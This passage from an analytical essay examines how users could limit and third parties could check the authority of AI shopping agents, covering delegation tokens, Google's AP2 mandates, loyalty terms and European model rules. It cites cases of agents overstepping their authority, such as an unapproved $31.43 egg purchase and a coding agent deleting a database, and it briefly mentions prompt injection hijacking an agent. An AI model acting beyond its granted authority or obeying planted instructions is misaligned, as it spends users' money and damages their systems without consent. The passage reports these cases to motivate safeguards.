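Even if the user had read every term and the AI agent could predict her wishes perfectly, she could consent only on her own behalf. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who tells an AI agent to write 100,000 social media posts that seem to come from many different people and falsely claim that an American politician is in the pay of a foreign country. An agent that did this would follow its user's preferences exactly, but nobody would think its conduct justified. Desai and Riedl want value alignment to make the agent refuse, so they expect alignment to do more than satisfy the user's wishes.

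Most conflicts between a user's preferences and other people's interests are mundane. When a user connects her email account to an AI agent, she lets it read messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to that. If a private seller lists a used bicycle for $40 instead of $400 by mistake, she might be happy for her agent to buy it at once, whereas an honest human assistant would probably ask the seller whether the price was right. Any right he has to undo the sale protects him from her preferences and doesn't depend on them.

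Agency law has always had to deal with third parties, such as sellers, but Riedl and Desai find that computer science has paid them too little attention. An engineer who treats a task as a matter between one user and one AI agent can account for the seller's interests only as something the user may care about.

Some harms to others arise from the combined choices of many users. Pasquale and Carter describe a banking app that offers its customers a small one-time discount if they let it track what they do in all their other apps. A customer might sensibly accept, but once enough customers have done so, the bank can see a great deal of their lives and make far more from this than it paid in discounts. An AI agent that knew each customer's preferences could accept the offer for millions of people in an afternoon, and every acceptance would match that customer's preferences. Pasquale and Carter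 suggest that the law might have to stop individuals from selling some control over their personal data, or set a minimum price for it.

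## Proposals for authority that users can limit and others can check

A user can tell her AI agent to buy one bottle of detergent for no more than $15, but the shop and the bank normally see neither limit. If the agent orders a year's supply, the shop ships it and the bank pays. Engineers, lawyers and card companies have proposed four ways to address this problem. Two would put the user's limits in a signed record that others check before a purchase goes through. The other two would leave the checkout as it is but change either what the provider owes the user or when a purchase binds her.

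### Credentials for AI agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or allow an app to read their calendar. Their design links three digital credentials, called tokens:

- An ID token from an identity provider, such as Google, confirms who the user is.
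- An agent ID token identifies the particular AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the AI agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has revoked it.

Suppose the woman wants her AI agent to buy household supplies from one shop until Friday. She signs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token that states those limits. At the checkout the agent presents its credentials, and the shop confirms with the identity provider that they are genuine and belong together. If the order includes a garden chair, the shop can see that the order exceeds her permission and refuse it.

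South and colleagues argue that shops would then need to rely less on apparent authority, because they could check what the user had allowed. Users would benefit too. The man's $400 limit on the bicycle did little to protect him because the shop couldn't see it, but a shop that has read the limit can't reasonably believe that the AI agent may spend $900. Revocation would also work better, because a shop that checked the token on Wednesday would find out that the user had withdrawn her permission on Monday.

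They also compare the design to the security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a buyer undo some orders if the shop skipped an agreed check. But a shop doesn't agree to such a check just by supporting a technical standard.

Expressing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as the files, accounts and websites an AI agent can reach. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of permitted resources, but it can't check whether someone has restocked a kitchen sensibly. South and colleagues propose letting the user describe her limits in plain language, having a language model translate them into formal rules, and asking her to review the rules before they take effect.

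If a resource limit had restricted the token that PocketOS's coding agent found to web domains, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever it guessed about the consequences. But Railway, the cloud host, would have had to enforce that limit. South and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on third parties. They also warn that users may miss errors in the translated rules, and that an identity provider could track which services each AI agent visits.

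The credentials also don't give an AI agent a right to enter a website. They would even have made it easier for Amazon to block Perplexity's Comet, because Amazon would have known whose software it was and which customer had sent it.

### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to payments. It records what the user has approved in mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and the shop, and a payment mandate, which covers the money.

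The example purchase below takes its figures from the sample records in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and its companion page on checkouts, and its order of events from AP2's *Flow Examples*. A woman wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers but will be away from her phone when they go on sale.

1. She tells her AI agent to buy one pair in her size for no more than $200.
2. The AI agent repeats back what it understands her to want and drafts two "open" mandates, so called because there is no basket yet. They specify the shoes, one pair, one permitted shop, the $200 maximum and an expiry time one hour away.
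3. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows her the draft. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates.
4. The AI agent fills a basket at the shop, which signs it at a price of $199.
5. The AI agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which might be her digital wallet. The credential provider checks them against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
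6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandates, its payment processor checks the payment mandates, and both return signed receipts.

The credential provider would have had to refuse the payment if the shoes had cost $210, and the shop would have had to reject a basket with two pairs. A mandate with a $400 limit would have stopped the purchase of the $900 bicycle before the shop started building it, and nobody would have needed to decide whether the AI agent was a tool or a legal agent.

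The one-hour limit suits a product launch but is too short for some other tasks. Another of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, which might take months. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the AI agent finish, so a user waiting for a lower price has to leave a permission open for much longer than someone who wants the shoes today.

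AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from misleading a language model, so it treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still make a poor choice among the permitted goods, but it couldn't spend more than $200 or send the money to a shop that the woman had not approved. Limiting the damage in this way is a more realistic aim than making the model impossible to fool.

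The mandates are also much better evidence of authority than a click on general terms, because they identify the goods, the shop and the maximum price. Their strength as evidence depends on who signed them. In one version of AP2, the mandate is signed with a credential from someone other than the AI agent's provider, such as the user's bank. In another, which the sample records follow, the provider signs with its own key after the user approves. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for her approval, and the provider has a stake in the dispute if she says that its software misunderstood her.

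The specification also leaves dispute resolution to others. The mandates and receipts can prove what each company saw, but they don't determine who pays if the credential provider skips its check and releases $210.

### How widely people use mandates

More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2's launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. On 28 July 2026, a tracker by the software company Lumar still listed AP2 as being in early pilots, with no verified production use by third parties. The tracker may miss private deployments, but it is better evidence of use than a list of supporters.

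Mastercard worked with Google on a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, says the scheme combines the consumer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Google and Mastercard gave both projects to the Alliance in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group will review and develop them, so the details may change.

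The card networks' own services are further along in deployment. In late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). That figure counts companies, not purchases, and doesn't measure the use of AP2. The same week, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that merchants and payment processors were still preparing for AI agents that pay with tokens. In early September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, had said that people were adopting AI for shopping but that agentic payments hadn't arrived, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

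### Terms that promise loyalty

The Loyal Agents project proposes that providers change their terms to voluntarily accept defined duties to the user, such as loyalty, care, obedience, confidentiality, disclosure, managing conflicts of interest and asking for confirmation. None of the four consumer products it surveyed in April 2026 had terms that did this. But the project points out that a company that builds an AI agent on someone else's model can accept such duties even if the model's developer won't.

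A shopping service might promise to choose products only in the user's interest, to disclose any commission before she buys, and to ask before exceeding her budget. The user would not have to configure anything. No shop or bank would check the promise in advance, and if the AI agent broke it, the shop would still be paid. The user would have a claim against the provider for breach of contract, and perhaps for breach of a legal agent's duties if the terms imposed them.

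A promise of loyalty covers conduct that a spending limit cannot prevent. A mandate to buy one bottle of detergent for up to $15 would allow the purchase of a bottle that earns the provider a $1 commission, but a provider that owed the user loyalty would have to tell her about the commission. Under agency law, a legal agent who takes a secret commission must usually hand it over to the principal, even if the principal lost nothing. A provider might avoid that remedy if the agreement makes its duty of loyalty only contractual.

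The rest of the terms also matter. If the provider promises loyalty but keeps a $100 cap on its liability and a ban on class actions, the promise costs it very little, because hardly anyone will bring an individual claim over a dollar and most users will never learn that they had one. A provider that took the promise seriously would exempt the promised duties from the cap and let an independent auditor check how its software ranks products.

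Under the proposal, the provider defines its own duties. It therefore doesn't have to accept unlimited liability, which a company could reasonably hesitate to do for software that sometimes makes mistakes. For example, it could promise never to take a hidden commission, which is entirely within its control, but accept only a limited duty of care when its AI agent chooses a hotel.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

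Promises in terms of service protect only the customers of companies that choose to make them. Legislation could protect everyone, and the European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and academics, has drafted model rules. Its members approved them on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

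The rules call a consumer's AI agent a "digital assistant" and treat it as a tool. Its acts generally count as the consumer's own, but one article limits this when the assistant acts unexpectedly. The user with a year's supply of detergent could therefore have a defence against the shop that she probably would not have under American law.

That defence disadvantages shops. According to the European Law Institute's account of a webinar on the rules, a commentator named Tang questioned whether they were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also suggested that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation, and she doubted that treating assistants as tools departs from agency theory. Her last doubt seems right, because a tool has no authority to exceed, yet a rule based on whether the user should have expected the assistant's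 act works much like a limit on authority.

Disclosure has been part of the project since its early stages. The principles in the European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* include disclosing that a digital assistant is in use and keeping businesses' existing duties to inform consumers before a contract. A shop has more reason to question an order for 100 boxes of dishwasher tablets if it knows that software placed the order.

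Slides from a 2023 University of Reading seminar list further principles from that stage. They cover the user's ability to set the assistant's parameters, disclosure of any parameters the supplier has preset, conflicts of interest, and protection of the assistant from manipulation. Under such principles, if an AI agent came with a $200 spending limit and a preference for partner shops, its provider would have to tell the user about both. The user could then change the limit, or choose another provider if she disliked the preference.

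The slides also contain a draft right for consumers to use digital assistants when they make contracts with traders. A term that restricted this right would not bind the consumer, and a trader could not design its website to keep assistants out. At least in Europe, Amazon could then not block Comet or enforce a ban on shopping through it. A workable version would need an exception for software that criminals can hijack.

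The defence for unexpected acts would still leave courts with difficult judgements. A $900 bicycle is unexpected when the limit was $400, but a year's supply of detergent is harder to judge if the user asked for "the household things we're running low on" and set no quantity. Parameters would help here too, because a purchase outside a limit the user had set is much easier to call unexpected.

### The egg purchase under each proposal

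Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 through his Instacart account. The table assumes the companies had adopted each proposal before he made the request.

| Proposal | What Fowler would have set or accepted | Likely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | Permission to search and fill baskets, but not to order | Instacart refuses the order | His ordinary login also works |
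| Signed mandates | No mandate, since he had not approved a purchase | No payment token, so no sale | Instacart already has his card |
| Terms that promise loyalty | A promise to ask before buying | Instacart keeps the money, and he has a claim against OpenAI | Few people would pursue a claim for $31.43 |
| European Law Institute's rules | Settings for a price search | He argues that he could not have expected a purchase and need not pay | Instacart may bear a loss it did not cause |

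The signed records would have prevented the purchase only if Operator had no other way to buy. Fowler had logged it in to an account with a saved card, so it could have ignored both systems and pressed the ordinary order button. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that can incorporate AP2, partly addresses this. Once the shop and the AI agent's platform have agreed to use mandates in a session, neither can go back to an unprotected checkout, but they don't have to agree to use them. Until shops stop accepting AI agents through ordinary logins, users will have to avoid sharing those logins.

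### Would anyone read the limits?

A user who accepts terms without opening them may approve a mandate just as quickly. In Anthropic's coding study, testers approved about 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. A fingerprint proves that the user was present but doesn't prove that she read the screen. The fingerprint may even leave her worse off, because the shop now has a signed record of her approval.

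The problem is worse because the AI agent drafts the mandate. If the agent has taken "running low" to mean a year's supply, the draft will contain the same mistake, and a user who hastily approves it with a fingerprint will give the agent express authority to act on that mistake. The translated rules in South and colleagues' design carry the same risk.

Supporters can fairly reply that a mandate is much easier to read than a contract. The woman buying trainers has to check a product, a shop, a price and a time, all on one screen. Their better argument is that a limit can protect her even if she never reads it, because a spending cap still blocks any payment above it. Unread contract terms mostly protect the company that wrote them.

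AP2's constraints allow a user to sign a mandate for household supplies that limits an AI agent to $60 an order, one order a month and twelve orders in all. If the agent buys the wrong things every month and she never checks, she could lose up to $720. If she checks the first delivery and cancels the mandate, she loses at most $60. Without a mandate, an agent with her card could spend up to her credit limit in an afternoon.

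The argument depends on the cap being low. If the provider set a default of $5,000 an order, most users would probably leave it there, and the provider could use the mandate as strong evidence against them. A blank field that users must fill in is better than a default, because even a careless person has to think of a number. The European Law Institute's rules and the duties that Loyal Agents proposes don't depend on the user's attention in the same way, since a duty to disclose commissions protects people who have never heard of it.

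### Choices inside the limits

Even a careful user can't list every choice in advance. A consumer who asks for a holiday under $3,000 "has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes", according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). The article adds that retailers like Target already treat those choices as the customer's own.

AP2's mandates can restrict goods, quantities, shops, prices and payment dates. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as a latest arrival time, but they will never anticipate everything that could spoil a holiday. The AI agent that booked a family's flights for the wrong weekend, for example, kept to their budget. South and colleagues accept that formal rules suit files and accounts better than open-ended tasks.

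But a limit is useful even if the user who set it didn't foresee the agent's mistake. A $3,000 cap on a holiday booking keeps the agent from spending $9,000, even if it books a bad holiday. Instructions to human assistants also have gaps, and the law of implied authority exists largely to fill them.

An AI agent can also ask the user about choices that her instructions don't settle. Under AP2, a shop that is unsure what she wants can require her to confirm. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard from September 2026, records the terms that a shop offered and the AI agent accepted, and it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves. This pause would help a user whose AI agent was about to turn a single purchase into a monthly subscription. Deciding which purchases to halt is difficult. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "prompt fatigue", while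 rare requests will let some serious mistakes through.

Duties on the provider are most useful for choices that a mandate leaves to the AI agent. Suppose the woman's mandate had allowed several shops, and the AI agent bought the $199 trainers from one that paid the provider a commission, although another sold the same pair for $120. All the signatures would be valid and the purchase would pass every check, so she could complain only if the provider owed her a duty of loyalty. The flights for the wrong weekend involved no commission, so the family would need a duty of care. If the right dates were in a calendar that the AI agent could read, a provider that had accepted such a duty would probably have to pay for the tickets, up to any cap still in its terms.
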